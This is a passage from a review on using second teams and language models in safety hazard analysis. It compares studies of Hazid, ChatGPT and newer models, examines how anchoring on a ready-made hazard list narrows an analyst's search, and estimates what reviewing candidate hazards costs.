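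In safety analysis, an estimate from two teams is most dangerous when it suggests that few hazards are missing. A manager who sees nearly matching lists may stop searching and leave dozens of hazards in place, while one who sees little overlap may waste some time on another search. The defence contractors' estimate of one missing hazard therefore deserves less trust than the warfarin estimate of 80, even though it looks more precise.

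Few organisations would pay for four separate HAZOPs to get a better estimate. But de Jong suggests that everyone write down hazards alone for a few minutes before the discussion starts, which would produce four or more separate lists at almost no cost. Briand and colleagues' results suggest that these lists might be enough for a rough estimate if somebody matches the entries carefully, though nobody appears to have tried it with hazards.

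## Software and language models as the second source

A program that suggests hazards would be a much cheaper second source than a second team. Engineers were already developing such programs in the late 1980s, often ones that simulated how faults spread through a plant. Since 2023 researchers have mostly tested language models such as ChatGPT. Most tests report how many of the program's suggestions were correct. An organisation would learn more from the number of valid hazards that the program found and its own team missed, but hardly anyone has counted these.

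### A program that follows faults through a plant

Hazid, a program from Loughborough University, carries out something like a HAZOP on a digital drawing of a chemical plant. Its library has a model of each type of equipment. The model records which quantities raise or lower others, which faults can occur and what harm a deviation can cause. Hazid connects the models the way the pipes connect the equipment, then searches for paths from a fault to a harmful consequence. In a water heater, for example, such a search would lead from a thermometer stuck at a low reading to too much heating and then to scalding water. Hazid also takes account of the fluid, so it can leave out a fire if the leaking liquid doesn't burn.

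McCoy, Crawley and Chung (2004), in *An Expert User's Trial of the Hazid System for Computer-Aided Hazop Emulation*, describe a trial in which Crawley, an experienced process safety engineer, judged Hazid's output. The test plant came from a HAZOP training course and had nine major items of equipment, and its drawing contained deliberate errors. At the usual rule of thumb of three hours per item, a HAZOP team would need about 27 hours. Hazid took 35 seconds, after an engineer had spent about three hours redrawing the plant and entering the operating conditions.

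The first run revealed that whoever redrew the plant had connected the pipes around a condenser wrongly. After the correction, Hazid handled flow, level and temperature easily but had more trouble with pressure. For example, it listed a downstream system as a possible cause of high pressure, which is normally wrong but can be right in places such as drains. It also missed leaks between the two sides of a heat exchanger, because the rule for them wasn't working at the time.

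Hazid produced about 150 groups of faults and consequences, some of them trivial. A HAZOP team drops a point once it agrees that the point doesn't matter, whereas Hazid reports everything its search reaches. Crawley found this tiresome at first, and said that sorting the results alone took more concentration than a meeting. But McCoy and colleagues think that even a wrong suggestion can be useful, because working out whether the suggested path is possible can lead an engineer to recognise another hazard. They didn't count the hazards that Crawley found this way.

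The trial could have measured what Hazid adds, because a HAZOP of part of the same drawing had found at least 35 errors and the drawing contained at least ten more known faults. But McCoy and colleagues don't report how many of these Hazid found, or how many it found that the HAZOP had missed. Crawley was also a co-author of the paper, and the other two had helped to develop the program, so their favourable verdict deserves somewhat less weight.

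A program like Hazid should be good at making up for lapses of attention, because it applies every rule to every item, including the last one on the drawing. It is much less likely to make up for missing knowledge. Hazid could trace an oil spill to ice falling on a valve handle only if somebody had already put falling ice into its model of a valve. It will therefore tend to miss the same things as the engineers who wrote its library.

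McCoy and colleagues also want the report to look as if a human team had written it. That seems unwise, because readers who think a team has filtered the entries will take the trivial ones too seriously.

### Early tests of language models

A language model doesn't need a hand-written equipment library, so it might mention falling ice simply because its training text included an accident report. The first tests measured how good its answers were.

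In early 2023, ChatGPT still ran on a version of GPT-3. Diemert and Weber gave it a description of their water heater and put 78 questions to it, such as whether sending the "enable" signal too early could make the outflow hotter than 90 degrees. They recorded only the first answer to each. Both of them then marked every word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Diemert and Weber found something useful in 50 of the 78 answers (64%) and an error in 46 (59%). The answers got worse as the system grew:

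| Version of the water heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with an error | Useful words | Incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 49% | 11% |
| With valves | 28 | 20 | 14 | 44% | 17% |
| With a second feedback loop | 44 | 25 | 29 | 28% | 36% |

One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the outflow. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but its explanation was that the valve doesn't affect the outflow's temperature. In fact, the incoming water cools the tank. An analyst who believed the explanation might overlook the opposite hazard, in which the valve stays shut while the heater runs.

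Diemert and Weber counted an answer as useful if it helped an analyst judge whether the prompt pointed to a real hazard. Both are experienced users of STPA and could probably have answered most of the questions themselves, so a useful answer wasn't necessarily a new idea. They also suggest that wrong answers can help by exposing a gap in the system description, and McCoy and colleagues make a similar point about Hazid.

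Other early tests also gave mixed results. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which used ChatGPT for STPA, concluded that the model was inadequate on its own but might outperform experts if people designed the process carefully. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), an analyst uploaded the *STPA Handbook* and asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of its answers met the Handbook's rules. For example, "Thermal Control System Malfunction" is the failure of one part, not a dangerous state of the whole system, though it could still be useful later, when the analysts look for causes.

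Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction, and another study in which results varied significantly between hazard categories. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each do an STPA and a second kind of analysis without help. Both models had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

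In November 2023, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 how six ordinary products could fail or injure someone, and then asked it for an FMEA table (*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*). Thirteen safety professionals assessed the results for five of the products, giving 24 assessments in all. They rated the list of failures at least "good" for completeness in 79% of the assessments and for accuracy in 71%. They thought less of the scores in the FMEA table, rating the likelihood scores "poor" or "fair" in about 70%.

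The experts' comments are more informative than their ratings. One expert was surprised that ChatGPT had thought of safety devices failing. Another pointed out that its list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, even though it needs regular outside inspection. A third said that the guidance on hammers would make as much sense if "hammer" were replaced with "steak, car or airplane". ChatGPT also recommended keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use whiteboard markers.

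Collier and colleagues chose the products from a US government database of recalls, so they could have checked ChatGPT's lists against known defects. For example, 2.2 million hammers were recalled because the head could come off. But they asked experts for their opinions instead of counting how many of the known defects ChatGPT had listed.

All of these models are now out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well a current model would analyse a water heater, but researchers still commonly score models the same way.

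### Correct suggestions and new ones

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same plant drawing and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were "semantically valid" (roughly, that they made sense). A worksheet can resemble the experts' because it uses the same vocabulary and layout, even if many of its causes don't lead to their stated consequences.

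Neither figure shows what the models would add to a human team. A model that copied the experts' worksheet would get full marks for similarity and contribute nothing. The share of valid scenarios also says little about whether anyone had already thought of them. Suppose a team has found 60 of a plant's 100 hazards and consults one of two models:

| | Candidates | Valid | Share valid | Already on the team's list | New valid hazards |
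|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 18 | 90% | 17 | 1 |
| Model B | 150 | 45 | 30% | 25 | 20 |

Model B raises the team's total from 60 to 80, whereas model A raises it to 61, even though model A looks three times as good. In the notation used earlier for overlapping lists, a second source adds q(1 − p) − C, which doesn't include the share of its suggestions that are correct.

That share affects how much time the review takes. At a minute per candidate, the team would spend two and a half hours on model B's list, and 130 of the 150 entries would be wrong or already known. For a chemical plant, 20 extra hazards are well worth that time, but a team that grows tired of bad suggestions may start rejecting good ones too. Reviewing candidates can easily take longer than generating them. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026)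 describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, whereas the offshore HAZOP that Turner timed took more than 11 hours for 201 lines. Much of that time went on working out whether each hazard was real, which somebody would still have to do for the 200 generated rows.

Scoring against an expert's list can count a new hazard as an error because the list doesn't contain it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a comparison of a model's work with the answers in the *STPA Handbook*. The model linked some losses to hazards where the Handbook had no link, and the researchers judged these links valid. Automatic scoring would have counted them as errors.

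According to Liang and Sin, few HAZOPs from industry are available to compare with the models' output, so researchers usually compare different ways of using the models with one another and ask experts for their opinions instead.

### Tests of newer models

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its 3,000 cases come from real car projects, where certified safety engineers wrote them in workshops. In every case the car drives forward or accelerates when it shouldn't, but the situation varies in details such as the road, weather, speed and people nearby. The model has to describe what happens and who is in danger, then rate the risk.

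A second language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. Most scores for naming the people at risk were above 0.9, but no model averaged more than 0.20 for the chain of events that leads to the accident. Wu and colleagues describe the models as good at writing plausible accounts of hazards, which is hard to reconcile with the low scores for the chain of events. They traced many errors to details of the situation that the model had left out.

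The models did poorly on the risk ratings as well. Carmakers rate hazards from A to D, with a lower category, QM, for those that need no special safety measures. The best score across the categories was 0.26 out of 1, from GPT-5.5. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of A, B and C hazards wrongly rated QM rose from 15% to 41%. Some of the disagreement may be no worse than disagreement between people, as Shebl's two hospital teams gave different scores to every failure they had in common. Wu and colleagues did not have a second team of engineers rate the same cases from scratch, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

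SAFARI doesn't test whether a model can find a hazard that people missed. It gives the model the malfunction and the general hazard, then scores its answers against the experts' descriptions. A model that identified a danger the workshop had overlooked would get no credit for it and might score lower.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that divides the work between an ordinary program and a language model. The model suggests losses, hazards and a control diagram. The program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. The model therefore has to address every combination, but its answers may still be poor.

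The researchers then applied the tool to itself and similar tools. It identified dangers such as a model call that nobody logs, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. From these they wrote eight rules for tools of this kind, alongside 21 rules for the analyses themselves. In a later run, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together reproduced all eight and 18 of the 21, while a weaker pair of models reproduced three and 12. This suggests that stronger models produce more thorough analyses. But the researchers checked for each rule by searching the analysis for certain words, and they had written the rules themselves using the same procedure. The test shows that the tool can reproduce its makers' conclusions, but it doesn't show whether the tool can find hazards they overlooked.

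Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that asking a model to list hazards in a single prompt doesn't suit safety engineering, partly because the output is hard to trace to its sources. The institute's own step-by-step workflow, in which the model also looks things up in documents, did better than simple prompting but was less complete than experts working alone. That result would rule out replacing experts with the workflow, but not using it alongside them, because a less complete list can still contain hazards the experts missed.

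### Counting the hazards that people missed

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right count. The study examines the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool that automatically plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. Experts had already analysed the tool twice, listing 68 possible failures for one kind of treatment and later 290 for the wider planning process. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers then looked for more, each using a language model (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two smaller models). They chose their own models and prompts, and one participant gave the model the user manual.

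The models produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and merged 67 duplicates. That left 79 failures that neither earlier expert analysis contained, even though one of those analyses had 290 entries. Most of the 79 were minor. The team scored them using the same method as Shebl's teams, and the risk priority numbers averaged 36 out of a possible 1,000. Only three exceeded 125, the threshold an earlier study had used for high risk.

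All three concerned responsibility. The highest, at 360, was that staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. The other two were that everyone assumes a colleague is checking the plan, and that nobody is assigned to check the outlines the software draws. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that these were real risks, although their own procedures already guarded against them.

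It is debatable whether the top failure was new. One of the earlier analyses had already listed staff skipping necessary physics checks because they trust the automated plan too much. Nair and colleagues count theirs as a separate failure because its cause is confusion over roles rather than excessive trust. A stricter reader would call it at least a partial match, which would reduce the number of high-risk discoveries from three to two.

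A bigger problem is that there was no second human team to compare with the models. People who analyse the same system separately nearly always produce many entries that the others missed. In the antibiotic study, 33 of the second team's 50 failures were missing from the first team's list. The physicists and engineers, who had at least three years' experience with the planning tool, would surely have found some new failures in the same hours without a model. They also steered the models through several rounds of questions, so they deserve some of the credit for the 79.

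Nair and colleagues also removed failures that the earlier analyses had already listed, but don't report how many they removed. That number would have shown how much the models' ideas overlap with the experts'. If the models had reproduced nearly all of the 290 earlier failures as well as adding 79, they would be very good at this kind of analysis, but if they had reproduced only ten, the 79 would mostly show that they look for failures in different places from the experts.

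The models were much less useful for deciding which failures mattered. Their average score for the 79 failures was 110, three times the experts' average. The order of the scores matters more than their size, and for any two failures, the models' and experts' scores agreed on which was riskier only about 53% of the time. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, though chance would give 50%.

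The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) includes an anecdotal report from manufacturing. A researcher named Xu reportedly used ChatGPT to analyse products such as electric scooters and car seats, and it identified some failures that human analysts had missed. The review doesn't give the number of these failures.

The clearest count comes from penetration testing, in which people look for weaknesses in a computer system by trying to break into it. This resembles brainstorming-based safety analysis, except that testers can often check a suspected weakness by exploiting it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 testers in 20 matched pairs, with only one member of each pair allowed to use a language model. The 20 with a model found 104 different weaknesses between them, and the 20 without found 62. Both groups found 46 of these, while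 58 were found only by testers with a model and 16 only by testers without one.

The group without a model missed nearly half of the 120 weaknesses that the two groups found between them. The group with a model missed 16, but 11 of those were in the two most serious classes, and the highest individual score went to someone working without a model. The model therefore didn't simply add to what people would have found anyway. Some of the 16 may have been missed by chance, since two groups of 20 people would never produce identical lists.

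The 58 also doesn't show that the model thinks of weaknesses that don't occur to people. Testers with a model found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses each, compared with 4.1 for those without. Someone who works twice as fast will get to weaknesses that others had no time for, even with the same ideas. Faster work would still be valuable in a safety analysis, where teams regularly complain of too little time, but extra hours for the team might achieve the same.

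A modest change to Nair's design would give a better test for safety analysis. Two human teams and a model would analyse the same system separately, and judges who didn't know the source of each entry would decide which were valid. The first team's list would be the baseline, and the test would compare how many valid hazards the model and the second team each add to it. The judges should also rate how serious each new hazard is.

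Checking a model against past accidents, as researchers have done with human teams, is difficult because the model has probably processed published accident reports during training. If it correctly names the cause of a famous accident, that may not show that it could have predicted the accident. A clean test would need accidents that happened after training ended or that have no published account.

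### Do models overlook the same hazards?

If different models made unrelated mistakes, an analyst could ask five of them and combine the answers. Collier and colleagues tried something similar, also putting their questions to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. The models' lists overlapped only partly, and each included some helpful entries the others lacked and some invalid ones. The researchers therefore recommend combining several models, but found merging the lists by hand "hugely burdensome".

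The duplicates in Nair's study show that there is a limit to how many new failures extra models can add. The team used four models and deliberately varied the prompts. After it removed the meaningless and irrelevant candidates, 146 remained, but 67 of those (46%) repeated another. A fifth model would presumably have added fewer new failures than the fourth.

Some omissions are common to all the models in a test. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave five models readings from several safety sensors. They almost always raised the alarm when one reading exceeded its limit. But in the 20 scenarios where several readings were high at once and each was just within its limit, all five rarely or never gave a warning, with both ways of presenting the data. Consulting all five would therefore have been hardly better than consulting one. Experts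 still need to check the benchmark's answer key, so some of the missing warnings may have been unnecessary. The task also differed from brainstorming, because the models had to interpret readings rather than imagine hazards. Still, the result is worrying because part-by-part analysis also tends to miss combinations of conditions that are each acceptable.

Research outside safety analysis suggests the same. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this applies to hazards, better models will find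 more of them, but a second model will be less likely to catch those the first one misses.

In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke and colleagues re-examined experiments in which some people had used ChatGPT to help come up with ideas. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike than those of the other participants. A company that gave every analyst the same model could therefore lose some of the variety that makes separate lists worth collecting.

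Differences in wording complicate all such comparisons. In an early version of Tetteh's tool, two models appeared to disagree about everything because they had given the same controllers different names. The researchers then switched to comparing the words in each entry, but this still gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing meanings. Counting unmatched entries as new ideas could therefore greatly exaggerate a second model's contribution, just as strict reading can when comparing two human teams.

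For a team choosing a second source, it matters more whether models miss the same hazards as *people*, and there is less evidence on this. Models learn from what people write, so they should be good at listing well-known hazards that a particular team forgot. A current model would almost certainly list the missed doses that some hospital teams left out, because textbooks on medication errors discuss them at length. Unless somebody told it, a model would be much less likely to know that the electronic record at one London clinic might not match the paper record that patients carry. The teams in that study didn't mention this hazard either, so a model would probably have missed it as well. Someone who worked with both records every day would have been a better second source for it.

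## When the analyst should see the second list

A team that wants a second list of candidate hazards, from another team or from a language model, can arrange the work in three orders:

- The second list comes first, and the analyst reviews it and adds to it.
- The analyst and the second source make separate lists, and somebody merges them.
- The analyst's list comes first, and the second source then looks for gaps in it.

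The first order is the quickest, and Siddique calls it the default in research on AI and safety engineering. Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool that works this way, writing a full analysis for the engineer to judge. This order may also improve the search. Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest that a language model can get round an engineer's confirmation bias because it has no attachment to the design.

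An analyst who is shown a model's list may check what is on it and stop looking for what isn't. Suppose the list for the water heater contains a stuck thermometer, a welded switch and a set value of 95. All three are right, so the analyst approves them and feels nearly finished. The list omits the mismatch over which water the thermometer measures. The analyst might have noticed it by reading the description afresh, but instead reads only to confirm the three entries.

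*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two kinds of error people make when an automated aid misleads them. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. In safety analysis, errors of omission are usually worse, because a colleague may later strike out a wrong entry but nobody reviews an entry that was never written.

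### Siddique's model of the three orders

Siddique calls the narrowing effect of a ready-made list the "competence shadow" and models it as four losses. Each number is the share of the analyst's ability that remains:

| What happens when the analyst sees the model's list first | Share left |
|---|---|
| The list defines what sort of thing counts as a hazard | 0.8 |
| Most of the effort goes into checking entries, not looking for others | 0.3 |
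| The analyst drops some of their own hazards because the model didn't list them | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, these leave about 0.10. Siddique assumes that the analyst would find 85% of the hazards alone (p = 0.85) and the model 65% (q = 0.65). After seeing the model's list, the analyst finds only about 9% of the hazards that the model missed. The three orders then give:

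- Second list first: q + (1 − q) × 0.10 × p = 68%
- Separate lists, merged: 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − p)^k × (1 − q) = 88%, where k is the number of analysts and 0.12 is the share of hazards that everybody misses
- Analyst's list first: p + (1 − p) × 0.7 × 0.7 × q = 90%, where the analyst accepts 70% of the model's valid additions, and seeing the analyst's list costs the model 30% of its ability to find them

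Siddique says that the parameters are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the 68% is only a worked example. The harshest assumption is probably the 0.3, which means that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% as much. Extra time made little difference in the software inspection experiments by Kantorowitz and colleagues, so losing search time may reduce what people find by much less than this assumes. But doubling the 0.3 to 0.6 raises the result only to 71%. Most of the shortfall comes from starting with a model that finds 65% and then adding little to it.

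The arithmetic also contains mistakes. Siddique derives a condition for when the first order is at least as good as the analyst alone. With the stated parameters, the model would have to find about 84% of the hazards to meet this condition, but the paper prints 74%. A model that finds 75% would pass the printed threshold, even though the formula gives a final result of 77%, below the analyst's 85%.

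The 88% for merged lists assumes three human analysts, while the other two results assume one. With one analyst the formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the analyst finds alone. This is impossible, because a merged list contains everything the analyst found. The formula subtracts the 12% of hazards that everybody misses, but the analyst's 85% already allows for them. If the analyst finds 85% of all hazards and 12% are out of reach, they must be finding nearly 97% of the rest. With that correction, one analyst and the model together find about 87%. The model also adds almost nothing to the three-analyst figure, which is still 87.8% without it.

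The 90% for the third order is also not comparable with the 88%, because only the formula for merged lists includes hazards that everybody misses. If we leave these hazards out and let one analyst accept 70% of the model's valid additions in both cases, merging gives 92% and asking for gaps gives 90%. With these assumptions, asking for gaps can never do better than merging, because the only remaining difference is the handicap from seeing the analyst's list. If we put the hazards that everybody misses back in, no order can exceed 88%.

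Only the reasoning behind the model survives. The first order is risky if seeing a ready-made list greatly weakens the analyst's own search. The third is weaker than the second if the analyst's list narrows the model's search. Experiments have tested both conditions, though mostly outside safety analysis.

### Reviewing a ready-made list

The experiment closest to a hazard review comes from software. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults and weaknesses in small programs and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. The developers did a third of the reviews unaided, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

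| Average per review | Unaided | GPT-4's review first | Complete list first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues that developers received and kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues that they added themselves | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review (typical) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, but developers who started from them ended up with about as many issues as developers who started without them. Those who had the reviews added fewer issues of their own and mostly stayed near the lines GPT-4 had commented on. They didn't save time either, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

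These figures allow a rough check on Siddique's guesses. Going from 42% to 50% means that developers found about 14% of the planted issues GPT-4 had missed, compared with 50% unaided. They therefore kept a bit more than a quarter of their ability, whereas Siddique assumes 17% before any time pressure. The estimate is crude, because it subtracts an average from a median and GPT-4 may have missed the issues that people also find hard, but it suggests that the shadow can be large.

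In the *Beyond Automation* experiment with 40 security testers, every tester who had a language model began by giving it the whole task. When one model reported that it had run out of ways to get in, the tester told it to explore more widely, and it went on to break into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. Of the 13 testers who reached the internal network with a model's help, 12 got in through the same program. Two unaided testers got in through a gateway that nobody with a model managed to exploit.

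Older studies show how strong errors of commission can be. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, which might be wrong less often or on harder images.

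Siddique also cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. Using AI improved their performance on tasks within the AI's abilities but lowered it by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond them. A hazard analysis mixes both kinds of task in one worksheet, and a model's list doesn't show where the model's knowledge ends.

Careful review doesn't seem to be enough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and about the same share of the omissions.

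### Does it help to go first?

The evidence for writing one's own list first is encouraging but weaker than the warnings about anchoring might suggest. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of arguments supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who started alone ended with 5.6 ideas on average, against 3.9 for the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and those who started alone also spent about a quarter longer on the task.

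Their ideas also resembled GPT-4's significantly less. This is partly because nobody can copy a suggestion they haven't seen, but it is still a benefit, since a second list adds more when it differs from the first.

Medical trials are less clear-cut. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of a case. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

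This result contradicts Siddique's argument less than it seems to. The AI scored 87% on its own, well above the unaided doctors, so it made sense to stay close to its answer. In Siddique's formula too, the first order always beats the analyst alone if the model is better than the analyst. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they may increasingly be better than analysts at finding well-known hazards. But a model that is better on average would still miss different hazards than the analyst, so the merged list would contain more than either list alone.

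In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five specialists diagnose rare hormonal diseases alone and then revise their answers after seeing an AI's. Three other specialists and three trainees had the AI's answers from the start. Accuracy was similar, but the specialists who first diagnosed alone ended up agreeing with the AI more, which simple anchoring doesn't predict. Their final diagnoses correlated with the AI's at between 0.72 and 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who had the AI's answers from the start.

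The groups were tiny and contained different people, so the gap could partly reflect who was in them. But an opinion that arrives just before the final decision plausibly carries extra weight. The doctors also had to name a single leading diagnosis, so accepting the AI's meant dropping their own, whereas a hazard list can include both. Listing hazards first therefore protects the analyst's ideas only if the team keeps the ones missing from the second list.

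Analysts may not want to write their own list first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred an AI review upfront to one they could question when they wanted, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Preference is weak evidence about performance, as people's fondness for group brainstorming shows.

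In some cases it still makes sense to show the analyst the second list first. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the three trainees who had the AI from the start got 49% to 62% of diagnoses right, while unaided trainees averaged 23%. A beginner with little to write down may gain more from a good draft than they lose by anchoring on it. A reviewed draft would also surely have been better than nothing for the seven processes that a Finnish children's department had no time to analyse.

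### The second source can anchor too

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the AI together with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 29 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers.

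*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing a doctor's list of diagnoses changes a model's own list. It used 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models named at least three of an expert's diagnoses in 66% of runs before seeing the expert's list and in 94% after. When the list came from an imaginary doctor who had missed the right diagnosis, the models were 5.4 percentage points less likely to include that diagnosis than when they worked alone. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

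That is the situation that matters for a second source, because its purpose is to supply what the first list lacks. The experiment differs from the third order in one respect, since the researchers asked for a full diagnosis, not for gaps. Asking for gaps discourages the model from repeating entries, but it doesn't stop the model from adopting the analyst's view of the system. If the list covers only what happens inside a clinic, the additions may well be limited to the clinic too.

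Models also seem poor at noticing what is absent from a document. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists after researchers had either removed two correct entries or added two wrong ones. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. Using stronger reviewers and giving them more information changed the size of the gap, but they still caught a larger share of the wrong entries. *One note in three* (2026), a study of automatically written medical notes, reports that models asked to find problems did little better than chance at spotting missing content. A procedure that listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note caught about 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones.

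These tasks had a known right answer, while a hazard list nearly always has gaps, so even a model that suggests additions at random will sometimes fill one. The two-step result still favours having the model write its own list from the system description and comparing the two lists afterwards. This is the second order of work, and with a language model it takes only a few minutes longer than the third.

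### What it costs to review 40 candidates

Suppose a model returns 40 candidates, of which 12 (30%) are valid. If the team already has eight of those, someone has to review all 40 to find the four new ones.

At the pace of the offshore HAZOP that Turner timed, about three and a half minutes per line, 40 candidates take two hours and 20 minutes. The cost depends mostly on how many people sit through it:

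| Who does the work | Person-hours | Person-hours per new hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst reviews all 40 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| A team of six reviews all 40 together | 14 | 3.5 |
| One analyst reviews all 40 and passes eight to the team of six | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| For comparison: Turner's HAZOP, 14 people, 104 new hazards | 162 | 1.6 |

The third arrangement takes about as many person-hours per hazard as the HAZOP did. That seems reasonable, because hazards that a team has already missed once should take more effort to find than the first hundred. With only one new hazard among the 40, finding it would take about 5 person-hours, which is still little for a chemical plant but perhaps not for a hospital ward that has an afternoon for the whole analysis.

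The analyst will also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject 30% of the valid candidates and wrongly accept 10% of the invalid ones. On average, 2.8 of the four new hazards get through, and so do 2.8 of the 28 invalid candidates. Half of the additions would be wrong, even though the analyst rejected 90% of the invalid candidates. A stricter analyst would let fewer invalid candidates through but also lose more real hazards. An invalid entry takes up a few minutes of the team's time, while a lost hazard may kill someone, so the analyst should send the team any candidate they are unsure about. The table therefore allows for eight candidates rather than four.

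If the analyst reviews the second list before doing their own search, the two hours and 20 minutes of review come out of the search time, unless somebody extends the schedule. If the model is given the analyst's list and leaves out the eight duplicates, the review is 28 minutes shorter. But with Siddique's illustrative 30% handicap, the model would also miss about one of the four new hazards, and saving 28 minutes doesn't justify that.

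### Long lists

However, real lists can be much longer than 40 entries. Tetteh and colleagues' tool wrote between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and one analyst would need nearly 11 hours to review 183 of them. A tired reviewer will skim and may miss the important entries among the trivial ones. Most of the new failures that language models suggested for the radiotherapy planning tool were minor. Two outside developers also rated the extra issues that GPT-4 contributed in the code reviews as minor on average.

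Much of this objection is right. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, and a list that is 70% wrong will produce many.

Some popular remedies would make things worse. One is to let the model rank its candidates and review only the top of the list. In the radiotherapy study, the models' rankings matched the experts' little better than chance, so important hazards could be anywhere on the list. Another is to run the model many times and keep only the suggestions that recur. Lopez and colleagues found that keeping suggestions that appeared in more than half of 20 runs cut the harmful advice that models had copied from doctors by 58% to 84%, depending on its severity. That is sensible for treatment advice, where a rare suggestion is probably a bad one, but for hazards it would tend to remove the unusual candidates that the team is least likely to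 have thought of.

Asking the model to explain each candidate hazard may help, but only if the explanation makes the hazard easy to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove this effect. A useful explanation would name the part of the drawing and trace the path from cause to harm, so that the reviewer can check the drawing to see whether the path exists.

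The most dependable protection is for analysts to review the second list after finishing their own search. Their own list then already exists, so fatigue affects only the additions. If time is still short, the team can ask for candidates on only the most dangerous parts of the system and review those properly.

### A practical procedure

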